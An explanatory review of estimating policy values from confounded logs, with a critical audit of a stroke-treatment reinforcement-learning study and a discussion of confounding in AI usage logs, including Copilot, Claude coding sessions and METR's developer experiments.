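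If the recorded situation includes only whether the patient is alive, FQE wrongly predicts a ten-day survival rate of about 0.1%. On any day, half the living patients who get drug A survive, so FQE multiplies ten factors of 0.5. This treats all living patients as interchangeable, although those who have already survived on drug A are certain to survive on it again. Adding the previous day's drug to the recorded situation corrects the estimate. Importance weighting also gives the right answer because it uses complete histories.

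### Recovering a hidden factor from its structure

An analyst can infer some persistent factors from the log. Kausik and colleagues consider factors that stay fixed for each patient and take only a few values, such as whether the patient has diabetes. Their method groups patients whose conditions evolve in similar ways, evaluates the policy within each group and averages the results, weighting each group by its size. This gives a single estimate instead of an interval.

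Grouping patients by hidden type requires long records and types that respond differently enough to tell apart. Kausik and colleagues prove that when records are too short, patients of different types can have identical distributions of histories, which makes the grouping useless. They tested the method in a sepsis simulator with 60 decisions per patient, after hiding diabetes status and glucose readings. Grouping patients gave more accurate estimates of policy value than ignoring the hidden factor. However, they had altered the simulator to fit the method's assumptions, and the real sepsis records in the earlier studies have at most 18 steps.

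Yu, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Two-way Deconfounder for Off-policy Evaluation in Causal Reinforcement Learning*, allow some hidden factors to change over time. Each factor must either stay fixed for one patient, as education does, or affect all patients equally at a given time, as weather or a public holiday does. With 1,000 patients and 18 time points, this leaves 1,018 sets of hidden values to estimate instead of 18,000. A neural network learns these values together with the behaviour policy and how patients' conditions change. The analyst then simulates the new policy in the learned model.

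In a linear simulation, this approach estimated policy values more accurately than assuming only fixed factors or letting every patient have a separate hidden value at every moment. The theory requires both the number of patients and the length of their records to grow.

The method excludes factors specific to both a patient and a moment, such as a doctor noticing that one patient suddenly looks worse. That is a common reason for changing a sepsis treatment. The time index must also match the timing of the hidden cause. If step 5 means the twentieth hour after admission, it falls on different dates for different patients, so a shared value for that step can't represent a holiday or a staff shortage.

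### Combining several confounded sources

Combining data from several places may help when no single log is enough. Liao, Ren and Yang (2026), in *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding*, learn a policy for a target setting from logs that differ in their populations and what they record. One hospital might have an instrumental variable, while another records suitable negative controls. The method uses these variables to estimate how actions affect rewards and later situations, then combines the results for the target hospital.

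The analyst must know which relationships are the same across the hospitals. If a drug's effect differs between hospitals for an unrecorded reason, combining their logs can give the wrong answer. The proxies must also carry enough information about the hidden factors, as in the proximal methods for a single log.

Liao and colleagues choose the policy with the highest worst-case value among the values statistically compatible with the data. This protects against chance and poor coverage but, unlike a bound based on Λ, not against wrong assumptions about the instruments or proxies. For linear models with a single decision, they prove that the chosen policy's shortfall from the best policy shrinks with the square root of the sample size. Their numerical experiments support the method.

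Carranza and Athey (2025) minimise the worst-case loss over mixtures of several source populations, without estimating how actions work in a particular target setting. Gong and Zhang (2025) calculate causal bounds from different datasets and use the bounds to speed up later experiments.

### Choosing a method

An auditor should choose a method based on what is known about the hidden factor. Choosing the method that gives the narrowest interval would favor methods that rely on strong assumptions.

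| What is known about the hidden factor | Method | What it returns |
|---|---|---|
| It influenced one decision at a known time | Namkoong and colleagues | Worst-case bounds for a chosen Γ |
| It has no memory, and there are a limited number of decisions | Robust FQE from Bruns-Smith and Zhou | Worst-case values and a cautious policy for a chosen Λ |
| It has no memory, and the process runs indefinitely with few possible situations | Kallus and Zhou | Bounds on the long-run average reward |
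| It is fixed for each patient, takes few values and leaves traces in long records | Grouping method from Kausik and colleagues | A single estimate |
| Each factor is fixed for one patient or shared by everyone at a given time | Yu and colleagues | A single estimate |
| The log contains two suitable proxies for it | Proximal methods | A single estimate |
| Several sources have complementary instruments or proxies | Liao and colleagues | A policy for the target setting |
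| It persists, changes for each patient separately and has no good proxies | One-decision bounds as a minimum test | A possible reason to reject the claim, but no proof that it is robust |

The last row describes much of intensive care, where a doctor's impression of a patient lasts from one decision to the next, changes as the patient does, and is rarely recorded in full. Methods that return a single estimate in this situation get their precision from an assumption that the log may not support, so they can look more useful than they are.

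### When a wide interval is informative

A wide interval is informative if a plausible hidden factor could produce its extremes. Suppose clinicians confirm that unrecorded signs could double the odds of treatment, and the interval for a new policy at Λ = 2 includes values well below that of current practice. The log then isn't enough to show that the policy is better or that it is harmful, because the true value could be anywhere in the interval.

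The width may instead come from the calculation, as it did with the simple bounds in the sepsis simulation.

Bruns-Smith tested for this kind of slack by constructing a process, including the hidden factor, that matched the log and stayed within the limits on confounding. If the new policy's value in that process equals the lower bound, the bound can't be tightened without more assumptions. In three of the four environments the two values were practically identical. In the gridworld the gap was about 0.002 to 0.03 with 28 decisions, and it almost disappeared with 508.

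Knowledge about how the hidden factor affects outcomes can also narrow the interval. Λ limits only the factor's influence on actions, so the worst case may involve an effect on patients that doctors would find implausible. Bruns-Smith added a parameter Δ, which limits how much the hidden factor can change the odds of moving to each next situation. In the gridworld, bounds without this limit could no longer show an improvement at some Λ below 3. With Δ = 2, the lower bound stayed above the behaviour policy's value at every Λ tested, up to 10. An auditor should ask clinicians for such a limit before looking at the results, because afterwards it is easy to pick one that supports the claim.

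The MIMIC-III result is hard to classify by these standards. With more than two actions, the calculation gives each action its own worst case, even when those worst cases could not all occur together, which makes the interval too wide. For about 1,600 starting situations, the ordinary policy's worst-case value was −1 or lower, although −1 already means certain death. This suggests extreme pessimism or errors in the regression. But the interval could also be too narrow, because the method assumes that hidden factors do not persist from one decision to the next, as chronic illness does. The result is good reason to reject a confident claim that the policy saves lives, but it gives little idea of the policy's actual value.

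Even wide bounds can help in planning an experiment. Bruns-Smith and Zhou simulated an algorithm that learned by trying actions and used bounds from a confounded log to rule out implausibly high values. The algorithm performed better with these bounds than without the log. When it treated the log's estimates as correct, it performed much worse than without the log.

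## A complete audit of a stroke treatment policy

The checks described so far come mostly from separate studies. A study from August 2026 applied many of them together to test whether a learned policy would choose better drugs for stroke patients than their doctors did. The first estimates suggested that it would, but the estimated gain shrank towards zero after further adjustment. The author, who works for the medical AI company JLK, attributes this to a distinct kind of confounding, but an unreliable estimator is a better explanation.

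### The registry and the first estimates

The data come from CRCS-K, a nationwide Korean stroke registry with 129,033 admissions to 20 hospitals. The study used the 44,894 patients who arrived after a guideline change in April 2018 and had a disability score recorded three months later. All had ischaemic strokes, in which a clot cuts off blood to part of the brain. The policy chose one of six treatments in the acute phase and again at discharge. Each treatment consisted of one or more of antiplatelet drugs, anticoagulants and statins, or none of these.

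The outcome was the modified Rankin Scale, which runs from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death). The reward was the score divided by −6, so each one-point drop in the score raised the reward by 0.167.

The author first compared five families of learning algorithm, in nine configurations, on an earlier version of the problem. None showed a clear gain over the doctors. The later analyses used a single configuration of conservative Q-learning, which avoids predicting high values for actions that are rare in the log. The author tried 14 reward designs across the project.

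With the standard reward, fitted Q-evaluation (FQE) estimated the policy's gain over the doctors at +0.0069 (95% interval 0.0001 to 0.014, p = 0.048). That is about 0.04 Rankin points, equivalent to one patient in 24 improving by one point. Adding a penalty for early neurological deterioration raised the estimated gain to +0.0101 (p = 0.0002).

### Subtracting the predicted prognosis

The author suspected that the reward mostly reflected how ill patients had been on arrival. To test this, the author trained a model that explained 70% of the variance in patients' three-month scores, then subtracted each patient's predicted score from the reward. The estimated gain fell to +0.0033 (p = 0.132), and to +0.0025 (p = 0.291) when the reward also included a deterioration penalty adjusted in the same way.

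| Outcome used in the reward | No penalty | Raw penalty | Adjusted penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | +0.0069 | +0.0101 | Not reported |
| Minus predicted prognosis | +0.0033 | −0.0065 | +0.0025 |

The paper describes a two-by-two factorial design that crosses raw and adjusted outcomes with raw and adjusted penalties. However, one cell is missing, and the published effects instead match the first two columns. In those columns, adjusting the outcome lowers the gain by 0.0036 without the penalty and by 0.0166 with it, an average of 0.0101 (p = 0.001).

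Adjusting the outcome lowers the estimate from +0.0101 to −0.0065, and adjusting the penalty as well raises it to +0.0025. The outcome adjustment accounts for 218.6% of the net fall, which is more than 100% because the penalty adjustment reverses part of the initial drop.

A replication with one-year outcomes in 35,744 patients showed a similar pattern. The gain was +0.0133 (p = 0.001) with the raw outcome and −0.0004 (p = 0.843) after the subtraction. The author calls the cause "reward-embedded confounding", meaning that the reward includes the effect of baseline severity, which makes the policy look better than it is.

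### Why the subtraction should change nothing

Let $g(x_0)$ be the prognosis predicted from what doctors knew before the first decision. Subtracting it from the outcome gives

$$\bigl(E[Y^{\pi_e}]-E[g(x_0)]\bigr)-\bigl(E[Y^{\pi_b}]-E[g(x_0)]\bigr)=E[Y^{\pi_e}]-E[Y^{\pi_b}]$$

Neither policy can alter $x_0$, so the subtraction lowers both values equally and their true difference stays the same. The same reasoning applies to the adjusted penalty. For any one policy, the three estimates that include a penalty (+0.0101, −0.0065 and +0.0025) therefore estimate the same quantity. Introducing the penalty, however, changes the goal.

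The best policy also stays the same. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved this in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* for potential-based shaping, a class of reward changes that includes this subtraction. Wiewiora (2011) showed in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several learning algorithms, such a reward change has the same effect as changing the initial values.

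An estimate can still change, as in the log of 1,000 patients. Average survival is 0.58 in severe cases and 0.91 in mild ones. The true gain from "always treat" over "never treat" is 7.5 percentage points. Suppose an analyst subtracts the average for each patient's severity group from that patient's outcome, then compares the two policies.

| Estimator | Gain with raw outcomes | Gain after subtraction |
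|---|---|---|
| Adjusts for severity | 7.5 points | 7.5 points |
| Ignores severity | −15 points | 4.8 points |

Only the estimate that doesn't adjust for severity changes. A large change is therefore a sign that the estimator has adjusted badly for a variable in the log. This is ordinary confounding by a recorded variable, and every clinical outcome depends on baseline severity in this way. If the log had no severity column, the prediction would be 0.745 for everyone and the estimate would stay at −15 points.

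The subtraction brings the poor estimator's result closer to the truth but leaves it 36% too low. The audit allowed for a similar underestimate of up to 27%, which would raise +0.0033 to about +0.0045. An FQE model that adjusted properly for severity would not need this correction.

### What could have moved the estimate

One likely cause is that the policy changed. The effective sample size rose from 0.21% of the log under the standard reward to 2.5% after the subtraction. Importance weights depend on the policies, not on the reward, so the two figures must describe different learned policies. Isolating the effect of the subtraction would have required evaluating one fixed policy with both rewards.

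The figure of 0.21% is a serious problem in its own right, because it means the weighted log carried about as much information as 94 patients. The largest weight was almost $10^{15}$. The policy recommended anticoagulants far more often than doctors prescribed them to patients with atrial fibrillation. The author concluded that importance weighting was unusable and that FQE was the least problematic alternative. But FQE has the same shortage of data and extrapolates to make up for it. A doubly robust estimate with capped weights differed from FQE by 0.055, eight times the gain in question. After the subtraction, the difference was 0.007, which was within the author's agreement threshold of 0.02 but still twice the estimated gain.

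Regression can give biased estimates even when the log records every confounder. *Bayesian regression tree models for causal inference* (Hahn, Murray and Carvalho, 2017) describes one cause, regularisation-induced confounding. Flexible models are usually regularised to favour simple patterns and avoid fitting noise. If severity has a complicated effect on outcomes and also drives treatment, the model may understate that effect and attribute part of it to the treatment. Hahn and colleagues expect the problem to be worst when treatment effects are small and doctors treat according to expected outcome, as they often do in stroke care. They recommend giving the model an estimated propensity as an extra input.

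The study contains evidence of such a poor fit. In a check without reinforcement learning, the author trained one outcome model on 40,571 patients who received statins at discharge and another on 4,403 who did not, then averaged the difference between their predictions. Subtracting the same prognosis from both groups should not change this difference, but it fell by 75%, from 0.0355 to 0.0088. The original 0.0355 equals 0.21 Rankin points, yet an appendix reports a benefit of 0.006 points, apparently using the same method, patients and raw outcomes.

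FQE can also fail to converge over repeated rounds, even if its model can represent the correct answer. In *Fitted Q-Evaluation without Bellman Completeness via Occupancy Weighting*, van der Laan and Kallus (2025) explain that this can happen because each regression fits best where the log has most data, which may not be where the new policy leads. They propose weighting the regressions towards situations and actions that the new policy would produce. These weights would be unstable here because there is so little overlap. With only two decisions, errors also have little chance to build up over rounds, so poor extrapolation is the greater worry.

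The true difference could have changed in one way, through prognosis model inputs recorded after treatment. The paper describes the model's inputs as available at admission, but the same list seems to include disability at discharge, length of stay and discharge destination. The paper reports removing these from the policy's inputs, but only six treatment indicators from the prognosis model's. If discharge disability remained in the prognosis model, the subtraction also removed any benefit of acute treatment that was visible by discharge. An auditor should ask for the final list of variables before interpreting the result.

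### Fifteen evaluations of the same patients

Chance may explain much of the variation between rewards. The p-values come from a t-test on 15 evaluations of each policy, produced by five-fold cross-validation repeated with three random seeds. The test assumes that the 15 results are independent, but they all come from the same set of patients.

The results are not independent, because any two training sets within a repetition share three quarters of their patients and every repetition uses the same 44,894 people. Running more seeds would keep lowering the p-value without adding any patients. The paper also reports a stricter test based on the three seed averages, in which the standard reward's gain is not significant.

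Claude Nadeau and Yoshua Bengio proposed a common correction for overlapping training sets. If $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the individual results, it replaces $\sigma^2/15$, the usual variance of their average, with

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{15}+\frac{1}{4}\right)$$

where 1/4 is the size of the test set relative to the training set. This makes the standard error 2.2 times as large. The author cites the correction but applies it as an increase of only 12%. In the usual form, the p-values become roughly 0.35 for the standard reward, 0.04 with the deterioration penalty and 0.09 for the one-year outcome. None comes close to 0.0036, the author's own threshold after allowing for 14 reward designs.

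A better method is to resample patients. *Bootstrapping Fitted Q-Evaluation for Off-Policy Inference* (2021) proves that rerunning FQE on resampled logs gives valid intervals in large samples for linear models. The method can also compare several policies on the same data. *Off-Policy Fitted Q-Evaluation with Differentiable Function Approximators* (2022) gives a version for a wider class of models, including neural networks.

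### An E-value that grows with the sample

The author reports an E-value of 18.37 for the gain of +0.0101. Taken literally, an unrecorded confounder would need risk ratios of at least 18 with both treatment and outcome to explain the result. The E-value formula requires a risk ratio, however, and a difference in policy values is not one. The author created a substitute from the estimated gain $\hat\Delta$ and its standard error:

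$$\widehat{RR}=\exp\left(\frac{|\hat\Delta|}{\text{standard error}}\right)$$

The standard error shrinks as the sample grows, so this ratio can become arbitrarily large for any nonzero gain. It measures how precise the estimate is, which has no bearing on how much confounding would overturn it. The author's sensitivity analysis shows this, since the data and the estimated gain are the same in every row.

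| Evaluations counted as independent | E-value |
|---|---|
| 3 | 18.37 |
| 5 | 35.79 |
| 15 | 302.43 |

*Outcome-wide longitudinal designs for causal inference* (2018) gives the standard approximation for continuous outcomes, $RR \approx \exp(0.91\,d)$, where $d$ is the difference divided by the outcome's standard deviation. *Robust Causal Inference for EHR-based Studies of Point Exposures* (2025) uses it for weight change after bariatric surgery and obtains E-values above 2.

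In the stroke data the standard deviation is 1.7 Rankin points, or 0.283 on the reward scale, so a gain of +0.0101 gives $d$ = 0.036, a risk ratio of 1.03 and an E-value of about 1.2. The standard reward's gain gives an E-value of 1.17. These figures are approximate because the penalty changes the spread of the reward and the policy alters treatment for only some patients, but both E-values are far below 18.

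The author acknowledges that the conversion is non-standard and probably gives too high a value, but concludes that a large E-value can miss reward-embedded confounding. The example can't support that conclusion. The theorem behind the E-value, set out in *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), applies to risk ratios and does not cover the exponential of a test statistic. A correct E-value would have shown that very weak confounding could explain the gain.

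### Recurrent strokes and the size of the benefit

The paper also directly analyses recurrent strokes in 32,583 patients, adjusting for the estimated propensity of each treatment. It finds no significant reduction in recurrent ischaemic strokes within three months from statins, dual antiplatelet treatment or anticoagulants (p = 0.12 to 0.23). This analysis compares individual drugs, so it does not test whether the policy assigns them better than doctors do.

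One result suggests that the adjustment was inadequate. Among patients with atrial fibrillation, the rate of recurrence of any kind was 1 percentage point higher in those who took anticoagulants (p = 0.019), although guidelines recommend these drugs for them. The author attributes this to confounding by indication, because the treated patients had more severe strokes and only 527 patients went untreated. The same bias could hide a real benefit in the other comparisons.

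The paper reports that two further methods failed their own checks. Hospitals' prescribing rates were unsuitable as an instrumental variable because they were related to other differences between patients or hospitals. A comparison of hospitals before and after they adopted new drugs failed because the hospitals' outcomes had already been following different trends.

The author calls the remaining gain clinically small because it is about 2% of one Rankin point, and one point is the smallest change that matters. *Minimal Clinically Important Difference of Scales Reported in Stroke Trials* supports that threshold for an individual patient, but applying it to a population average is misleading. Lin and Saver (2020), in *The Minimal Clinically Important Difference for Achievement of Substantial Reperfusion*, list thresholds of 1.3%, 5% and 6.5% more patients with a favourable outcome, and the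 lowest comes from the same survey of experts that the author cites for the one-point threshold. A gain of +0.0025 would be equivalent to 1.5% of patients improving by one point. Not all of them would reach a favourable outcome, but a benefit of that size could still matter.

### The six-step checklist

The author turned this experience into a checklist for clinical reinforcement learning, which has not been externally validated. None of the three earlier papers it was applied to, including the one on the AI Clinician, had reported FQE or the last three steps. The final column adds changes that follow from the problems above.

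| Step | Result in the stroke study | Suggested change |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the algorithm's own value predictions with FQE | Predictions were 5 to 131 times higher | Also resample patients to get an interval for FQE |
| Require an effective sample size of at least 10% | 0.21% | Treat a failure as a warning about FQE too |
| Calculate an E-value | 18.37 with the penalty | Divide by the outcome's standard deviation, or use Λ |
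| Subtract predicted prognosis from the reward | Gain fell from +0.0069 to +0.0033 | Keep the policy fixed and use only information from before treatment |
| Try other causal methods | Most found little or no benefit | Make them answer the same question about the same policy |
| Check whether subgroup results are stable | Larger apparent effects in severe strokes | Choose the subgroups in advance |

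### What three further checks would add

The study shows that the original gain is too fragile to support a claim that the policy beats doctors, though it remains unknown whether the policy would help patients. It also shows that this log is poorly suited to testing a policy for repeated decisions, because 98.3% of the recorded features were the same at both decision points.

A target trial protocol would expose a problem with the discharge decision. The patient counts for the six discharge treatments add up to all 44,894 patients, including 744 who died in hospital. If the registry recorded all of those deaths under "no drugs", they would make up 29% of that group, and withholding drugs would look far more dangerous than it is. The protocol would also have to account for about 4,900 patients whom the author excluded because their three-month score was missing, and whose strokes had been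 more severe on average.

The simplest negative control is the predicted prognosis, provided it is based only on information from before treatment. An auditor would enter it as the reward and run FQE on one fixed policy. Treatment cannot change this prediction, so the true gain is zero and any other estimate is the estimator's error. To look for unrecorded confounding, the auditor would need a negative control outside the model's inputs, such as hospital admissions in the year before the stroke.

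For a Λ analysis, the auditor would ask doctors how strongly unrecorded concerns, such as frailty or a risk of bleeding, affect their choice of drugs. By a rough calculation, the gain of +0.0069 could disappear at a Λ of about 1.2, a change of only 20% in the odds of treatment. This calculation treats the problem as a single decision and assumes that the policy changes treatment for a third of patients and that outcomes are normally distributed around the predicted prognosis.

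## Judging claims about AI models and agents from usage logs

The stroke registry recorded which drugs doctors chose. Usage logs of AI systems record similar choices by users and staff, who pick a model, decide which tasks to give it and step in when it struggles. They choose partly by how hard a task looks, and difficulty also affects whether the task succeeds.

The log of 1,000 patients could equally describe 1,000 tasks given to a coding agent. Severity would correspond to the difficulty of the task, treatment to a person taking over the task, and survival to success.

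| Difficulty | Who finishes | Tasks | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | A person takes over | 400 | 240 | 0.60 |
| Hard | The agent alone | 100 | 50 | 0.50 |
| Easy | A person takes over | 100 | 95 | 0.95 |
| Easy | The agent alone | 400 | 360 | 0.90 |

In a log that doesn't record task difficulty, 82% of tasks succeed when nobody intervenes and 67% succeed after a takeover. Current practice succeeds 74.5% of the time, so a manager might expect to raise that to 82% by telling staff never to intervene. But only 70% of all tasks would succeed without takeovers, so the new rule would cause 45 more failures per 1,000 tasks.

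### Three choices that confound usage logs

| Choice | Common reason | Likely effect on a simple comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Which model does the task | Harder tasks go to the stronger model | The stronger model looks worse than it is |
| Which tasks people delegate | People delegate what AI does well | AI's success rate looks higher than it would be across all tasks |
| When a person steps in | The agent's run is going badly | Stepping in looks harmful |

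Takeovers also create immortal time, because a run must last long enough for someone to take it over. Runs that succeed quickly are therefore all credited to the agent, which makes takeovers look worse than they are. An analyst can avoid this error by comparing each run that was taken over only with runs that were still going at the minute of the takeover.

### Combining a small experiment with replayed prompts

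A company can remove the confounding in model choice by assigning models at random, but this disrupts users, so such experiments are usually small. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (Jin and Syrgkanis, 2026) combines a small experiment with a large usage log and a simulator that reruns models on stored prompts.

Their causal graph has five variables. The context $x$ contains the prompt and anything supplied with it. The user has a hidden state $u$, such as a preference or a level of expertise. A model $a$ produces an output $m$, which receives a score $y$ between 0 and 1. The hidden state affects both the choice of model and the score, which creates the confounding. The graph assumes that $u$ does not influence the output once the context and model are fixed, and that the model influences the score only through its output.

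For example, suppose half of all users are demanding, and the score depends on whether an answer is thorough or brief.

| Users | Score for a thorough answer | Score for a brief answer |
|---|---|---|
| Demanding | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Others | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Average of both groups | 0.75 | 0.50 |

A strong model gives thorough answers 90% of the time and a weak one 40% of the time. Demanding users choose the strong model 80% of the time, and other users choose it 20% of the time. We can estimate each model's value in three ways.

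| Method | Strong model | Weak model |
|---|---|---|
| Average score in the log | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| Replay both models, then apply the log's average score for each kind of answer | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Replay both models, then apply the experiment's average score for each kind of answer | 0.725 | 0.60 |

The last row is correct. The raw log reverses the ranking because most of the strong model's users are demanding. Replay restores the order, but the log's scores still come from the wrong mix of users. For example, 62% of the users who scored thorough answers were demanding. In the experiment, that share is 50% for both kinds of answer, because models were assigned at random and the user's hidden state did not otherwise affect the output.

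Jin and Syrgkanis prove the general result. Let $r^*(x,m)$ be the average score of output $m$ in context $x$ in the experiment. The value of model $a$ in that context is

$$q(x,a)=E_{m\sim p_{\text{sim}}(\cdot\mid x,a)}\bigl[r^*(x,m)\bigr]$$

where $p_{\text{sim}}$ is the distribution of outputs from the simulator. Averaging $q(x,a)$ over contexts gives the model's overall value. The log does not appear in the formula, so it can reduce the error of an estimate but can't make the comparison causally valid.

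The theorem covers only models in the experiment, and the average score in each model's randomised group is already an unbiased estimate of that model's overall value. Replay mainly makes better use of scarce scores, because a score for one model's output also helps evaluate any model that writes something similar. The same reasoning would extend to a new model whose outputs resemble ones that people scored in the experiment.

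### The five assumptions

| Assumption | What it requires | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Randomisation | A random draw chooses the model in the experiment | Users switch back to their favourite model |
| Valid replay | The simulator produces the outputs that users would have received, and the experiment covers similar outputs | The supplier has updated the model, or a web search now returns different pages |
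| Same outcome | A given user would give the same output the same score in the log, the experiment and later use | Users know which model wrote the answer and score it by reputation |
| No hidden influence on outputs | Once the context and model are fixed, the user's hidden state does not affect the output | The user guides the model over several messages |
| Matching contexts | The experiment draws its prompts from the population that the claim describes | Only volunteers take part |

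The fourth assumption excludes conversations and most work with agents. In a long exchange, an expert user corrects mistakes that a novice would let pass, so the final output depends on the user's hidden state. Replaying the logs can't show how the same person would have responded to a different model. An analyst could simulate users instead, but the simulated users' traits can change with the intervention.

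### Six estimators on summaries and code

Jin and Syrgkanis compare six methods, which differ in how they use the log to estimate the scores. In the summarisation test, 20 models summarised 48 news articles. A language model scored each summary for faithfulness, coverage, clarity and conciseness, and four invented user types weighted these qualities differently.

The main measure was regret, the average score lost by following a method's recommendations instead of using the best model for each article. The last column shows how much higher each method's regret was than the best method's, averaged over 48 settings.

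| Estimator | Use of the log | Use of the experiment | Excess regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVCI (cross-validated causal inference) | Part of one pooled regression | Part of the same regression, and a check that sets the log's weight | 4.8% |
| OBS-Only | Fits the scoring model | None | 7.9% |
| Grounded | Fits a first version of the scoring model | Fits a correction | 7.9% |
| EXP-Only | None | Fits the scoring model | 8.8% |
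| CVCI-Residual | Fits a first version and part of the correction | Fits the rest of the correction and sets the log's weight | 24.0% |
| Representation-EXP | Learns a small set of features | Fits the scoring model to those features | 77.6% |

The logged scores helped most when randomised scores were scarce. With 2,000 logged scores and 20 randomised ones, regret was 0.0128 for CVCI and 0.0170 for EXP-Only. With 200 randomised scores, EXP-Only did slightly better than CVCI, with a regret of 0.0121.

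These differences are hard to distinguish from noise. EXP-Only ignores the log, yet with 20 randomised scores its regret was 0.0170 in the run with a log of 2,000 and 0.0140 in the run with a log of 20,000. That gap must come from chance or some other difference between the runs, and it is almost as large as CVCI's advantage.

The best method also depends on the question. Representation-EXP was worst at recommending a model for each article but best at estimating each model's overall value, with a typical error of 0.020, against 0.048 for CVCI and 0.084 for EXP-Only. An auditor checking a claim about a model's average performance would care about the second measure. Adding a doubly robust correction from the experiment raised the errors of all three methods because the experiment was small, and splitting even 200 randomised scores among 20 models leaves only ten for each.

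The coding test used issues from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real GitHub issues with automated tests that can check a fix. For each issue, the researchers had one stored patch (a proposed code change) from each agent. They scored each patch on whether it fixed the issue and on its size, locality and focus. Representation-EXP was among the best methods when a successful fix had little weight in the score. The log-based methods did better once that weight passed about 0.25, and at a weight of 1, Representation-EXP's regret was 0.0415 higher than theirs.

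Representation-EXP did worse because its features described the patch's appearance. They explained 35% of the variation in scores when fixing the issue had no weight, but only 8% when it had full weight. Before relying on learned features, an auditor could similarly test how well they predict the outcome named in the claim.

Neither test used a real usage log. The researchers built both the log and the experiment by sampling from the same stored outputs, and they wrote the rule that made hidden user types favour certain models. OBS-Only did nearly as well as the best method on summaries, which suggests that this artificial confounding did little damage once the estimator had access to the output. Real users may choose models for reasons that bias the estimates much more. Jin and Syrgkanis advise confirming any deployment decision with a live randomised evaluation.

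### Comparing engineers with themselves

Some tools are so widespread that a company can no longer easily withhold them from a random group. *GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity* (Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill, 2026) studies one such tool at Microsoft, GitHub Copilot, which suggests code and responds to prompts. The study covered 16,223 software engineers over 43 weeks of 2025 and measured how many pull requests, or proposed code changes, each engineer completed.

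Engineers who use Copilot heavily may differ from those who do not, so the study compares each engineer's weeks with one another. The same engineer may also use Copilot more in a busy week, so the model adjusts for hours spent coding and browsing:

$$\ln E[y_{it}] = \alpha_i + \delta_t + \beta_1\,\text{coding}_{it} + \beta_2\,\text{browsing}_{it} + \beta_{\text{use}(i,t)}$$

Here $y_{it}$ is the number of pull requests by engineer $i$ in week $t$. The term $\alpha_i$ absorbs everything constant about the engineer, and $\delta_t$ absorbs anything that affected everyone that week. The last term depends on whether Copilot use was zero, low, moderate or high. Compared with weeks of no use, engineers completed 21% more pull requests with low use, 39% more with moderate use and 40.5% more with high use.

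If Copilot shortens a task, the coding hours saved are part of its benefit, and adjusting for coding time removes that part from the estimate. Heilman and colleagues therefore describe their estimate as an efficiency effect that may understate the total gain. The estimate would still be too high if something unrecorded about the week raised both Copilot use and output.

They ran seven tests for such problems, including two negative controls. Use of Microsoft's AI in Word, Teams and similar programs was almost unrelated to pull requests, with differences of at most about 3%. An engineer's Copilot use was also weakly related to teammates' pull requests, with differences of 1% to 2%. These results make general enthusiasm for AI or a team-wide deadline a less likely explanation.

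A third test is harder to interpret. It found that engineers also reviewed more of their colleagues' code in weeks of high Copilot use. Heilman and colleagues take this as evidence that engineers were not writing more code by reviewing less. But we would expect the same result if some weeks were more productive with or without Copilot.

Task type is the most worrying unrecorded factor. A week of small, routine changes suits Copilot and produces many pull requests, but a week spent designing one large feature may produce none. The measure of use includes suggestions, which accumulate as an engineer writes more code. The ratio of 1.405 has an E-value of about 2.2, so a factor associated with a 2.2-fold increase in both heavy use and pull requests could explain the whole result. Routine work could plausibly double the number of pull requests. The researchers also tested for smaller pull requests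 and easier types of task and found the results consistent with a real effect, but these tests depend on how well difficulty was recorded.

### Delegated work and retained work

*Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin, 2026) reports a similar within-developer comparison. It compares 487 work sessions in which developers at one software company used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, with 1,874 sessions from the same period in which they did not. It measures each session's survivor ratio, which is net lines added divided by all lines added or deleted. A session that adds 100 lines and deletes 10 has a ratio of 90/110, or 0.82.

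Excluding sessions that only added code, the average ratio was 0.540 with AI and 0.419 without it. Comparing each developer's own ratios with and without AI gave weaker evidence. The ratio was higher with AI for 14 of 21 developers, which could easily be chance (p = 0.19). A test that also counted the size of each difference gave p = 0.022, but that result was no longer significant when the analysis required more data from each developer.

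Even a clear difference would not show that AI changed how the work went, because developers chose what to delegate. If they had Claude build new features and did the debugging themselves, the delegated sessions would have a higher ratio even if AI had no effect. Comparing each developer's delegated work with their own other work removes differences between developers, but not differences between the tasks they delegate and the tasks they keep.

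Developers' choice of model could also hide a real difference between models. Sessions with Claude Sonnet and the stronger Claude Opus both had a ratio of about 0.55. But developers at the company often used Opus for planning and Sonnet for carrying out the plan, and Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues note that the stronger model's advantage could be offset if it was given harder work. In the researchers' benchmark tests, where every model received the same tasks, Sonnet solved 85% to 89% and the weaker Haiku 44% to 49%. This comparison involves different models and a different outcome, so it does not contradict the similar ratios for Opus and Sonnet.

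### When people keep tasks out of an experiment

Randomisation prevents confounding by indication only among the tasks that people submit to it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in early 2025 that AI tools made experienced open-source developers take 19% longer on their tasks. It began a second experiment that August with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The developers described each task in advance, and a random draw determined whether they could use AI for it.

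AI changed task time by −18% (interval −38% to +9%) for the ten developers who had also taken part in the first study, and by −4% (−15% to +9%) for the 47 new ones. METR (2026) considers these figures unreliable because 30% to 50% of developers said they had held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI. One developer said, "I avoid issues like AI can finish things in just 2 hours".

Developers can bias an experiment's estimate of the time AI saves by withholding the tasks where it helps most. Suppose AI halves the time for 30% of tasks and saves 5% on the rest, and all tasks would take equally long without it. The overall saving is 18.5%. If developers withhold all the tasks that AI would halve, even a perfectly randomised experiment on the remaining tasks will show a saving of 5%. That figure is correct for the submitted tasks but understates the saving across all the developers'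 work.

Other choices introduced selection before and after the random draw. Some developers declined to join, and a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably led more of them to decline. Some who joined were less likely to finish a task when the draw ruled out AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If the abandoned tasks were the longest, the remaining ones make work without AI look faster than it is.

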